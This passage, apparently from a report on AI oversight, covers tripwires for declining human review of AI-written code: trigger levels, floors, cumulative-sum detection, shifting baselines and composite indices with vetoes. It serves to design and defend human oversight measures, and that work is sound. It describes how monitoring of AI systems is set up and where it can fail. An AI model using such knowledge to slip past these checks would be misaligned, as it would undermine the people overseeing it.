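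The growth may not be linear either, and two readings aren't enough to determine its shape. If the index was at 1% in February and is following an S-curve, growing slowly at first and fastest in the middle, it would pass 50% about two months after August. A trigger would then have needed to be set at about 3% to give six months' warning. But the laboratory may already have handed over the easy tasks, in which case the index could level off below 50% and a tripwire that fired in August would look premature.

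If an indicator doubles at a steady pace, the calculation uses division:

trigger level = ceiling ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a frontier AI company who plans by assuming that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, and counting the doublings left until it reaches 40 hours. If 40 hours were the limit and the response took a year, the tripwire would have to fire at 5 hours, because the length would double three times during that year. People who saw a 5-hour reading against a 40-hour limit would probably think they had plenty of time.

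### Where the floor comes from

The calculation for the reviewed share used an assumed floor of 50%. A laboratory could base that figure on tests of its staff, a past period, a risk model or expert judgement.

Testing is the most direct way to find the *functional minimum*, the point at which people can no longer do the job. The laboratory plants known bugs in a sealed copy of its training code and asks engineers to find and explain them without AI help. It can do this before its overall reviewed share falls, because some teams will already review less than others. Suppose that teams with a reviewed share of 60% find eight in ten planted bugs, teams at 50% find seven, and teams at 40% find three. The functional minimum then seems to lie between 40% and 50%. But the teams that review least may also have the least experienced engineers, so the laboratory should check whether the same team gets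 worse at finding bugs as its own reviewed share falls.

The test should also resemble normal working conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who use an AI agent must pursue their own goal while approving its actions, checking its accuracy and foreseeing the consequences. An engineer who finds a planted bug in a quiet test without distractions may well miss it on a busy release day.

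The easiest way to set a floor is to use the figure from a past period when the laboratory was content with its oversight. In the public code repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people reviewed about 76% of accepted changes in early 2024. With a floor of 76%, the invented laboratory's trigger level would be 86%, and the tripwire would fire on the first day, when the share was still 80%. That could conceivably be right, but nobody has shown that reviewing 76% was necessary in 2024, or that it would be enough now that there is so much more code. Luck may also explain why there was no disaster in the reference period.

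A risk model instead spells out how a low share leads to harm. Suppose that one in 100 of the laboratory's 1,000 quarterly changes contains a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 80% of the flaws in changes they can explain, and nobody catches the rest:

serious flaws missed per quarter = 10 × (1 − 0.8 × reviewed share)

The laboratory misses 3.6 serious flaws a quarter when it reviews 80% of changes, and 6 when it reviews 50%. If it can tolerate no more than 6, the floor for the reviewed share is 50%. If reviewers actually catch 90% of the flaws, the floor drops to 44%, and if they catch 70%, it rises to 57%. The number of changes matters even more. If it grows by a fifth, the floor rises to 62.5%, above the 60% trigger level, so the laboratory could fall below its floor even if the reviewed share stayed the same.

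*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses risk models to set common thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities. It bases misuse thresholds on expected harm, taking into account how the harm could occur and how the developer releases the model. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but reports large uncertainties, and for biological weapons it still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. For automated AI research, it uses a simpler threshold based on increases in the rate of AI progress, which does not help set a minimum level of human review.

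It separates inputs that rest on outside evidence from those that are still assumptions, which is worth copying. In the invented model, the 1,000 changes are a count, and the laboratory could estimate the 80% catch rate by planting bugs. The tolerance of 6 flaws is a value judgement that someone has to make openly.

Developers don't always connect their thresholds to such a judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits OpenAI with defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it scores the company only 20% on defining its risk tolerance, partly because OpenAI did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

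Where data are missing, the laboratory can ask experts, preferably in a structured way. Each expert privately gives a lowest, a highest and a most likely value for the floor, with reasons. The experts then compare reasons and privately revise their answers. The organiser can include some questions with known answers to learn whose ranges deserve more weight.

The choice of experts can still bias the result. Most of the frontier-company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a clear path to automating AI research, while several academics saw major obstacles. The two groups may also disagree about how much human review a laboratory needs, so a panel drawn from only one of them would be a poor basis for a floor.

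### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, describe in some detail what a functional minimum would involve. Their *Cognitive Integrity Threshold* is the least understanding that a person must retain, in a particular domain, role and deployment, to be able to:

- check AI output beyond whether it looks plausible,
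- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and
- recognise when a task has gone beyond safe limits and needs escalating.

A person who falls short in one of these abilities can't make up for it with another. An engineer who notices every contradiction in an AI-written change but couldn't rebuild its logic during an emergency is below the threshold. An engineer who has forgotten much of a programming language's syntax can still meet it, because the standard is for overseeing the work, not doing it by hand.

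In Lin and colleagues' template, an organisation specifies what people must still understand, how to test this without AI assistance, and what failure would look like. In software engineering, people must understand the assumptions the code relies on and how it can fail. The tests include diagnosing planted bugs. One sign of failure is that engineers can debug only by handing the problem back to the AI.

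The proposal doesn't give a number. Lin and colleagues say the threshold is abstract by design, so that each domain can fill in its own requirements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it also does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough. Even a numerical threshold for each engineer's competence would not translate directly into a reviewed share, which is a proportion of changes. The laboratory would still need something like the planted-bug test to connect the two.

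Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold rather than weakening steadily. They argue that AI makes up for people's missing understanding as long as work is routine, so the loss shows only when something unusual happens and people have to work out what went wrong. This is plausible, but they haven't measured it, and their graph of the collapse is an illustration. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library and their ability to debug. These results support the claim that understanding erodes, but they don't show that oversight then collapses suddenly.

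The right trigger level depends on which of these is true. A floor set 5 points too low could be disastrous if there is a cliff, so a wide safety margin would be justified. If the decline is smooth, an error of 5 points in either direction changes the risk only a little. The invented planted-bug results look more like a cliff, since engineers find seven in ten bugs at a share of 50% but only three in ten at 40%. A real laboratory could look for the same pattern in its own results.

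### The objection that any line is arbitrary

Existing AI rules set thresholds at round numbers, which makes them easy to criticize. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, while US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10^26. The numbers needn't match, because the two rules impose different duties, but danger is very unlikely to begin at exactly a power of ten. A manager could reasonably object that a 60% threshold looks just as arbitrary.

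Field and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about red lines for automated AI research. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses it. The researchers were split on whether such lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties. One said it would be "a nightmare" to verify that people were following the rules. Another feared that AI might cross a line without much happening, in which case a ban would hold back progress for nothing. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting, to fixed thresholds.

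Red lines match the danger less well as they become more concrete. One participant proposed drawing the line at the point where people can't understand how a model works at all, which is close to what people fear but very hard to measure. Another proposed a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, which is much easier to check but could happen with humans still firmly in control.

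These interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common those reasons are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI model to help sort their positions. The point about concreteness comes from one participant, though Field and colleagues list the underlying problem among the three main challenges. The interviews were also about what AI can do, and a minimum level of human review might be easier or harder to define.

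"Arbitrary" can mean that nobody can justify the exact number, or that the indicator doesn't track the danger. The complaint about the number has a decent answer. In the invented risk model, plausible catch rates put the floor between 44% and 57%, which puts the trigger level between 54% and 67%. A trigger set at 45% would fire too late under any of these assumptions, and one set at 80% would fire immediately. The choice of 60% is partly convention, but evidence has ruled out most of the alternatives. One of the researchers called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a simple number is harder to reinterpret than a duty to use good judgement.

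However, the reply is weaker than it sounds. At 2 points a quarter, the share takes six and a half quarters to fall from 67% to 54%, and anyone who wants to avoid a delay can cite respectable evidence for 54%. A conventional number inside the range is useful only if people agree on it while the share is still well above the range. Measuring the catch rate would also help by narrowing the range, and would probably achieve more than further discussion of the number.

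The reply doesn't address the complaint about the indicator. If reviewers learn to recite explanations that an AI has written for them, raising the threshold from 60% to 65% won't help. The laboratory would have to change what it measures.

A threshold that is justified today may also stop being justified later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to reassess capability thresholds regularly, because society adapts as AI improves. A floor for human review should be reassessed too, since the inputs used to calculate it can rise or fall. The danger is that the laboratory will lower its floor from 60% to 55% just because the share is approaching 60%. To guard against this, it can set the dates for reassessment in advance and record every input to the calculation. A manager who wants a lower floor must then show, for instance, that reviewers now catch 90%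 of serious flaws.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

One participant in Field and colleagues' interviews worried that red lines set too early could hamper beneficial development, while those set too late would be useless. The laboratory must similarly balance the risk of false alarms, in which the tripwire fires although oversight has not declined, against the risk of misses, in which it fires too late to keep the share above the floor.

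False alarms can be common when the true share holds steady just above the trigger level. Suppose the true share is 62%, and the 4-point error is a 95% margin. Each quarterly reading then has about a 16% chance of being 60% or lower, and the chance of at least one false alarm over two years is about 75%. Each false alarm could delay a release.

The relative costs determine how much certainty the laboratory should demand before acting. A firing that comes earlier than necessary costs about as much as a strict false alarm, so this calculation treats them alike. If a miss is *R* times as costly as an unnecessary firing, the laboratory should act once the probability that waiting would lead to a miss reaches:

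1 ÷ (1 + *R*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the laboratory should wait until a miss is as likely as not. This removes the error term and lowers the trigger level from 60% to 56%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the laboratory should act once the probability of a miss reaches 5%, which gives a level of about 59%. The original 4-point margin corresponds to a miss being 39 times as bad, a judgement that people make without noticing when they use a standard 95% margin.

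Even a ratio of 99 raises the level only to about 61%, because this calculation covers only sampling error. Uncertainty about the floor could put the level anywhere from 54% to 67%, and a faster decline could raise it to 72%. A laboratory that is worried about misses should therefore also choose cautious values for the floor and the rate of decline. For example, it could use the 57% floor until it has better evidence about how many flaws its reviewers catch.

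People at the laboratory may underestimate *R* because the harm from a miss may come years later and fall on people outside it. The people responsible for release dates should not set this ratio alone.

The harm from an unnecessary firing also depends on what it obliges people to do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends requiring developers on a government-led project to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause. The invented laboratory could similarly require a report and a larger sample at 67%, and restrict new AI-written changes at 60%. A false alarm at 67% would then mean a few days of checking, so the laboratory could tolerate quite a few.

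## Detecting slow decline with baselines, rates of change and cumulative sums

If the reviewed share falls by 2 points a quarter, it takes ten quarters to drop from 80% to the 60% trigger level. The laboratory would probably like to detect the decline sooner, while the cause is recent and easier to fix. The trigger level can't help with this, because a reading of 68% is above it whether the share has been stable for years or was 80% eighteen months ago. To detect a decline, the laboratory has to compare each reading with a *baseline*, the reference value for judging change.

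The table applies three rules that a sensible manager might propose to the invented share, assuming for now that every reading is exact.

| Rule | Size of the gap | First fires |
|---|---|---|
| A drop of more than 5 points in a quarter | Always 2 points | Never |
| More than 8 points below the mean of the previous four quarters | Settles at 5 points | Never |
| More than 8 points below the fixed starting value of 80% | Grows by 2 points a quarter | Quarter 5, at 70% |

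The second rule fails because its baseline falls along with the share. When the share is 60%, the previous four readings are 68%, 66%, 64% and 62%, so their mean is 65%. When the share is 20%, their mean is 25%. The gap is 5 points both times, and the share could reach zero without setting off the rule. For any steady decline:

gap = rate of decline × (number of quarters averaged + 1) ÷ 2

An 8-point rule with a four-quarter mean therefore catches only declines faster than 3.2 points a quarter. An eight-quarter mean would catch this decline, but not one that was half as fast.

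### Moving baselines in fisheries and unemployment aid

People also move their baselines without any formula. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. Each new generation started with smaller stocks, so the profession gradually got used to the disappearance of species. Pauly was writing a short essay and did not measure how far anyone's baseline had moved, but the same thing could happen in a laboratory. An engineer who joins when the reviewed share is 66% and leaves when it is 58% has seen a fall of 8 points, and may not know that the share was once 80%.

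One reason to start recording early is that a laboratory that waits until its share has fallen to 70% will probably record 70% as its baseline. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and outside organisations begin tracking their metrics of automated AI research.

The US Extended Benefits programme pays additional weeks of unemployment benefit in states where unemployment is high. The law measures unemployment against a moving baseline, so a high rate alone is not enough to trigger the payments, as the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014) explains. Under the mandatory trigger, a state's insured unemployment rate, which is based on people claiming benefits, must be at least 5% over 13 weeks and at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years. States can also adopt a trigger based on total unemployment,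 which requires a rate of at least 6.5% and at least 110% of the rate for the same weeks in either of the previous two years.

If a state's total unemployment rate jumps from 5% to 10% and stays there, the state passes the comparison in the first year at 10%. It also passes in the second year, because the rate two years earlier was 5%. In the third year, both earlier rates are 10%, so the state would need 11% to qualify, and the extra benefits stop even though unemployment is still 10%.

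Congress faced this problem after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Some states were about to lose the extra benefits even though unemployment was, in the Congressional Research Service's words, "high, sustained—but not increasing". A law that the President signed on 17 December 2010 let states look back three years instead of two, according to the Service's *Temporary Extension of Unemployment Benefits* (2011). Each state had to amend its own law to use the option, which expired at the end of 2013. In the imagined state, the longer look-back would have kept benefits going for one more year, and then they would have ended for the same reason.

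An official advisory council objected to such comparisons in 1994 because they turned the programme on later and off earlier than it thought appropriate. It favoured a trigger of 6.5% total unemployment, with no comparison. However, without a comparison, a state with permanently high unemployment might never leave a programme meant for recessions. Comparing the same weeks of each year also removes seasonal swings. A laboratory whose reviewers take their holidays in the same quarter every year might want to do the same.

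The legal trigger required both a high level and a recent rise, so it could turn off while the level was still high. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it set a tripwire at "below 60%, and at least 10% lower than a year ago". Once the share had stayed at 40% for a year, the tripwire would turn off.

### How noise changes the comparison

The reviewed share comes from a sample, so readings jump around even when nothing changes. If the laboratory questions reviewers about 100 changes a quarter, the readings have a standard deviation of about 4 points, which means that roughly two thirds of them fall within 4 points of the true share. (The 95% margin for such a sample is about twice that.) If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the three rules have these chances of firing in a given quarter:

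| Rule | No decline | Decline of 2 points a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A drop of more than 5 points in a quarter | 19% | 30% |
| More than 8 points below the previous four quarters | 4% | 25% |
| More than 8 points below a fixed 80% | 2% | 7% in quarter 1, 50% in quarter 4, 98% in quarter 8 |

With noise, the first rule goes from never firing to giving a false alarm in about one quarter out of five. If the managers put the chance of a decline at 50% beforehand, one alarm should raise their estimate only to 61%.

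The four-quarter rule does rather better than it did on exact readings, since it fires about seven times as often during a decline as it does without one. But its chance of firing is 25% whether the share has lost 10 points or 50, so a manager who dismisses one alarm can usually point to a quarter without one soon afterwards. An alarm that compares each reading with a fixed baseline becomes more likely to fire as the decline continues, and is almost certain to fire by the eighth quarter.

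### Adding up small shortfalls

The fixed-baseline rule still wastes information, because it judges each quarter separately. Five readings in a row that are each 6 points below the baseline are much stronger evidence of decline than one such reading, yet none of the five would set off an 8-point rule. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for factory inspection that combines them, the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. For an indicator that gets worse by falling, it works as follows:

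S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + baseline − x_t − k)

Here x_t is this quarter's reading, S_t is the running sum, which starts at zero, and k is an allowance. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit, h. With a baseline of 80, k = 2 and h = 20, the exact readings give:

| Quarter | Reviewed share | Shortfall from 80% | Shortfall minus k | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 76% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
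| 3 | 74% | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 72% | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 70% | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 68% | 12 | 10 | 30 |

The sum equals the limit in quarter 5 and exceeds it in quarter 6.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, explains why the formula needs both the allowance and the reset at zero. A plain sum of deviations wanders away from zero even when nothing has changed, because random errors accumulate. Subtracting the allowance, k, each time pulls the sum back down, so only a real shift larger than k can keep it rising for long. The reset stops a run of good quarters from pushing the sum below zero, which would hide a later decline. The best value of k is half the shift that people most want to detect, so k = 2 suits a lasting drop of 4 points.

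The last time the sum was zero also indicates roughly when the decline began. In the table, that was quarter 1, so the estimated start is quarter 2, one quarter after the actual start. An engineer looking for the cause can then check what the laboratory changed around that time.

A fair comparison needs a simple rule that produces about as many false alarms as the cumulative sum. A rule that fires when the share is more than 12 points below 80% is about right, because 12 points is three standard deviations. On the exact readings in the running example, this rule fires in quarter 7, only one quarter after the cumulative sum. If the share declines half as fast, by 1 point a quarter, the cumulative sum fires in quarter 8 and the 12-point rule in quarter 13, more than a year later.

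### How often false alarms occur

Statisticians usually describe a chart by its *average run length*, the average number of readings before it gives an alarm. This should be long when nothing has really changed, because any alarm would then be false, and short after a real change, when it measures the delay before detection.

The SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a manual page for statistical software, tabulates these figures for cumulative sums. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the laboratory's settings correspond to k = 0.5 and h = 5 in the manual's units. The next table compares the manual's figures with those for the 12-point rule, which are calculated from the bell curve.

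| Lasting drop below the baseline | Average quarters to alarm, 12-point rule | Average quarters to alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 | 931 |
| 1 point | 336 | 142 |
| 2 points | 161 | 38 |
| 4 points | 44 | 10 |
| 8 points | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 12 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Another edition of the manual, SAS's *XCHART Statement*, quotes the statistician Lucas (1976) as saying that a cumulative sum finds a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. This agrees with the row for 4 points. The simple rule is faster only for a large, sudden drop. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both kinds of chart together for this reason, and the laboratory could likewise use a cumulative sum alongside its 60% trigger level.

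These figures are for a share that drops once and then stays level. A share that keeps falling will trigger either rule sooner than the rows for small drops suggest. Even so, the delays are worryingly long. If the reviewed share fell 4 points and then stabilised, the better method would take two and a half years on average to detect the drop.

The laboratory can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. An average wait of 931 quarters, or 233 years, for a false alarm seems far too cautious for a single chart. According to the table in Bourazas, lowering the limit from h = 20 to about 11.4 would cut the average wait to 100 quarters, or 25 years. The cumulative sum would then fire in quarter 4 of the running example instead of quarter 6, when the share is 72%. A limit of about 8.9 gives a false alarm every 50 quarters, which is slightly better than the 8-point rule, which gives one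 every 44 quarters and fires a quarter later.

The generous limit, h = 20, makes more sense if the laboratory keeps a separate chart for each of 20 teams. If each chart gave one false alarm per 100 quarters, the laboratory would have one to investigate about every 15 months. At h = 20, it would have one about every 12 years.

### Autocorrelation and short records

All these intervals assume that errors in different quarters are independent. In a laboratory they are probably correlated over time (*autocorrelated*), because a big project may depress the share for three quarters or a lenient examiner may accept weak explanations all year.

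Bourazas gives an example in which the chart should produce a false alarm every 200 readings. If half of each reading's deviation carries over into the next, the interval falls to 38 readings. With quarterly readings, that means a false alarm in less than 10 years rather than 50. When successive deviations tend to have opposite signs, the interval rises to 743 readings and the chart becomes slow to detect real changes. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, cite case studies in which standard charts led to "seriously misleading conclusions" on correlated data. They also describe proofs that the cumulative sum is the best possible method in one important sense. These proofs assume an abrupt change in independent data whose behaviour before and after the change is known, which differs considerably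 from a slow decline in review habits.

One remedy is to widen the limits. Another is to predict each reading from the earlier ones and apply the chart to the prediction errors, which should be roughly independent. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, surveyed methods of both kinds and found that errors in the prediction model often make these methods perform much worse. They also describe forecast recovery, in which the predictions adjust to the new level after a lasting shift and the prediction errors shrink again, as they would with a moving baseline. In their simulations, with charts set to give a false alarm every 500 readings, the best chart needed about 28 readings to detect the smallest lasting shift in independent data and 354 in one strongly autocorrelated series.

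A short record also makes the baseline and noise harder to estimate. In *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters* (2004), Jones-Farmer, Champ and Rigdon point out that people usually calculate the performance of a cumulative sum as if they knew the true baseline and noise, when in practice they estimate both from past data. The same three statisticians had studied a related chart, based on a weighted average of past readings, in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon, 2001). They found that estimation can make false alarms substantially more frequent and the chart less sensitive to real changes.

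Suppose the true reviewed share is a steady 80% but the laboratory sets its baseline at 82%. Readings will then average 2 points below the baseline and, based on the SAS figures, a false alarm will come every 38 quarters instead of every 931. If the laboratory sets the baseline at 79%, a real drop of 4 points will look like a drop of 3, and the average delay in detecting it will rise from 10 quarters to 17 on the same figures. A laboratory that uses the mean of its first four quarterly readings as the baseline has about a one-in-six chance of setting it at least 2 points too high, because that mean has a standard deviation of 2 points.

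*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) cites a recommendation to collect at least 300 observations before setting permanent limits for a chart of individual readings, which would take 75 years with quarterly data. A laboratory can't meet this standard and shouldn't claim to. Unlike a factory, though, it knows how many changes it sampled, so it can calculate the sampling error without waiting for a long record. It could also question reviewers about a few hundred changes at the outset to establish the baseline. But it can't calculate in advance how much the true share varies from quarter to quarter for ordinary reasons. Until it has several years of data, it should treat an interval of 931 quarters as the best case and expect the real one to be much shorter.

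### When a rate trigger is worth having

A rule based on the latest drop is a poor way to find a slow decline, but it can show when the share is falling by more than 2 points a quarter. The laboratory needs to know this because the 60% trigger level is safe only for declines up to that rate. The share may fall faster because the first estimate was wrong or because the decline has accelerated.

Suppose the share falls by 2 points a quarter for three quarters, to 74%, and the laboratory then lets its agents merge a new class of changes without approval. The share now falls by 6 points a quarter, to 68%, 62% and 56%. The trigger level fires in quarter 6, at 56%. If a decision and its effects take two more quarters, the share will have fallen to 44%, 6 points below the floor of 50%. A rule that fires when the share falls by more than 8 points in two quarters would fire in quarter 5, and the response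 would take effect in quarter 7, just as the share reaches 50%.

The cumulative sum would also have fired in quarter 5, but its alarm means only that the share has declined, which may call for no more than an investigation. The rate trigger firing shows that the laboratory set its trigger level too low. With the share falling 6 points a quarter, the level should have been 72%. The share is already below that, so the managers shouldn't wait for it to reach 60%.

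Noise limits how well such a rule can work. The table gives the chance that a two-quarter comparison will show a drop of more than 8 points, for each of the laboratory's two sample sizes.

| True decline per quarter | 100 changes sampled | 370 changes sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2 points, as assumed | 24% | 8% |
| 6 points | 76% | 92% |

With the smaller sample, the rule would often fire during the decline that the trigger level was designed for. The larger sample makes the rule usable but imperfect. Measuring acceleration directly is even harder because it requires comparing two rates, which takes at least three readings. With the smaller sample, that comparison has a standard deviation of nearly 10 points.

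Monthly readings would be too noisy to show the decline. If the laboratory spread its 100 interviews over three months, each monthly reading would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the difference between two months would have a standard deviation of nearly 10, while the true monthly decline is two thirds of a point. Pooling the interviews by year works much better. With 400 interviews a year, the standard deviation is about 2 points for each year and about 3 for the difference between two successive years, compared with a true fall of 8. But a yearly comparison comes too late to catch a sudden acceleration in the decline.

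More frequent readings help only if the laboratory pays for more interviews, and even then with diminishing returns. Chin and Apley note that measurements taken at shorter intervals are more likely to be autocorrelated. For example, the same unfinished project may lower twelve weekly readings in a row, which then provide much less information than twelve independent readings. Weekly data make more sense for an indicator that software can count in full, such as the percentage of agents' actions that pass through a monitor. A full count has no sampling error, so even a sudden fall of 1 percentage point deserves attention.

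### When the work changes

A fixed baseline can become outdated. The 80% figure describes the laboratory's work with the agents, staff and code it had at the time. If reliable new tools later take over many routine changes, 74% might provide as much real oversight as 80% once did. The cumulative sum would still grow by 4 points every quarter and set off the alarm in the sixth. If the laboratory restarted the sum, the alarm would sound again six quarters later, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

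Bodkin and colleagues' comparison of public code from early 2024 and spring 2026 has the same problem. Comments per line roughly halved, but the 2024 figure may not be the right standard for the longer code changes of 2026.

Revising the baseline by hand at regular intervals can be just as bad as letting it update itself. If the managers of the invented laboratory reset the baseline to the current share every four quarters and restarted the sum, the sum would climb to 12 each year and never reach 20. Each revision would look reasonable, because the work does change a little every year, but the share could fall to zero without an alarm.

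It is better to allow revisions to the baseline, but only openly. Someone has to propose the new one in writing, say what has changed about the work, and give evidence that a lower share now provides the same oversight. This evidence could come from a planted-bug test, but not merely from the share having been lower for some time. If the laboratory changes how it counts the share, it can calculate the figure both ways for a few quarters to show how much of a drop comes from the new definition.

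The old series should also continue. Suppose the laboratory revises its baseline from 80% to 74% after three years, for good reasons, and later to 68%. Its chart should still show every reading against the original 80%, and give the date and reason for each revision. A newcomer can then see that the laboratory has accepted a loss of 12 percentage points in two steps, and ask whether the two reasons together justify it. Continuing the series takes little work if the definition is unchanged. If the definition has changed, the laboratory may have to keep counting a small sample the old way, which its engineers will probably find tedious.

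Agreeing that 74% is the new normal changes what counts as a decline, but it doesn't change the 60% trigger level. Lowering that level would need separate evidence about the floor.

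## Combining several indicators without hiding a failure

A laboratory could have a reviewed share of 80% and still oversee its AI systems badly. Its reviewers might understand a change but have no authority to block it, or they might explain correctly what the code does and still miss a fault in it. The laboratory needs several indicators to cover these other parts of oversight, and it must decide in advance what to do when only some of them show a problem.

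One option is a *composite index*, a single number calculated from several indicators. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is meant for people who rank countries on qualities such as innovation, but much of its advice also applies to tripwires. Most people find one number easier to follow than a dozen charts, and managers can't realistically agree beforehand on a response to every possible combination of a dozen readings. However, the OECD warns that an index may disguise a serious failing in one area and make it harder to work out what to fix.

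Suppose, in an invented example separate from the falling reviewed share, that the laboratory gives itself four scores from 0 to 1:

- Review coverage is 0.9, because people review 90% of AI-written changes.
- Human comprehension is 0.2, because reviewers can explain only 20% of the changes they approved.
- Power to override is 0.9, because nine in ten orders to stop a change take effect in drills.
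- Detection of faults is 0.8, because reviewers and their tools find 80% of the faults planted in the changes they review.

The laboratory has agreed to act if the combined score falls below 0.5.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8) ÷ 4 | 0.70 | No |
| Geometric mean | (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8)^(1/4) | 0.60 | No |
| Minimum | Lowest of the four | 0.20 | Yes |

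Reviewers at this laboratory approve code that they mostly can't explain, yet both averages look healthy.

### Scaling, weighting and missing scores

The handbook divides the work into ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results. Whether an index hides the 0.2 score depends mainly on how its designers scale, weight and combine the scores, and on whether they test those choices.

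Indicators need a common scale before anyone can average them. A popular method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest value on record a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1. In a tripwire, this can bring back the problem of the moving baseline. If the reviewed share has ranged from 60% to 80%, then 60% scores 0. If the share later falls to 40% and the laboratory recalculates the scale, 60% scores 0.5, although it is no better than before. Measuring the distance from a fixed reference avoids this. The laboratory could set each scale so that 0.5 is the level at which it would act on that component alone. (The example uses plain proportions to keep the arithmetic simple.)

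The OECD describes weights as value judgements, whichever method produces them. Equal weights are a judgement too, and they favour whatever has the most indicators. If the laboratory had three indicators of coverage and one of comprehension, equal weights would make coverage count three times as much as comprehension. Experts can instead distribute a fixed number of points among the indicators, a method the OECD considers best for no more than 10 to 12 indicators.

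A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other defensible choices to find out which of them affect the result. Here the weight on comprehension varies, and the other three scores share the remaining weight equally.

| Weight on comprehension | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The tripwire fires under the geometric mean if comprehension has at least about 37% of the weight, but under the arithmetic mean only if it has more than 55%. Nobody could show that 40% is right and 30% is wrong, so a manager who wanted to avoid a delay could reasonably argue for 30%.

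Missing data can distort the index even more. The comprehension test probably takes the most staff time, so the laboratory might skip it in a busy quarter. If it then averages the other three scores, the index rises from 0.70 to 0.87. Filling the gap with an estimate is also risky, because most methods assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. The OECD gives the example of rich households, which are less likely to report their income. Similarly, the teams that understand their code least may be the most likely to postpone the test. The laboratory can remove the temptation to skip the test by treating a missing comprehension score as a failed one.

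### When a failed component should act as a veto

An index is *compensable* if a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. With an arithmetic mean, improving fault detection from 0.8 to 1.0 would offset a fall in comprehension from 0.2 to zero. With a geometric mean, the same improvement would offset a fall only from 0.2 to 0.16, because proportional changes matter. A geometric mean therefore gives people more reason to improve their weakest score. It still allows a lot of compensation, because comprehension would have to fall below 0.10 before the index dropped under 0.5. The arithmetic mean would be 0.65 even if comprehension were zero.

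A gain in one indicator can sometimes legitimately offset a decline in another. If people review 90% of changes and find 80% of the faults in them, they catch 72% of all faults. They would also catch 72% by reviewing 80% of changes and finding 90% of the faults in them. A laboratory that moved from the first arrangement to the second would lose no protection, so the move should not set off a tripwire.

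Comprehension and the power to override cannot be traded off in this way, because oversight requires both. If nothing else in the index can substitute for a component, that component should act as a *veto*, meaning that a low enough score fires the tripwire whatever the other scores are. Taking the minimum score amounts to a veto on all four components at the same threshold, which may be too strict for coverage. The minimum also ignores every score except the lowest, so it would still be 0.20 if the other three fell to 0.3.

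Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, propose combining a veto with an index to decide whether a company may release an AI model. Their index is:

index = G × (0.35 × foresight + 0.35 × justification + 0.30 × auditing)

The three scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the company has forecast hazards, justified its safety constraints and prepared to monitor the model in use. *G* is the product of one term for each critical tripwire, which is 1 if the model passed and 0 if it failed, so a single failure makes the whole index zero whatever the three scores are. The company may release the model only if *G* is 1 and the index is at least 80. In the paper's example, scores of 82, 88 and 79 with no breached tripwires give an index of 83.2, which passes.

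The gate stops a company from offsetting a critical failure with good paperwork, provided that someone has listed that failure as a tripwire. Inside the brackets, high scores can still make up for low ones. With perfect scores for foresight and justification, the index would reach 80 even if the auditing score were as low as 34. Amin and colleagues also list minimum scores for the separate components, which would prevent this, but they leave them out of the final release condition. They give the minimum for justification as 75 in some places and 80 in another.

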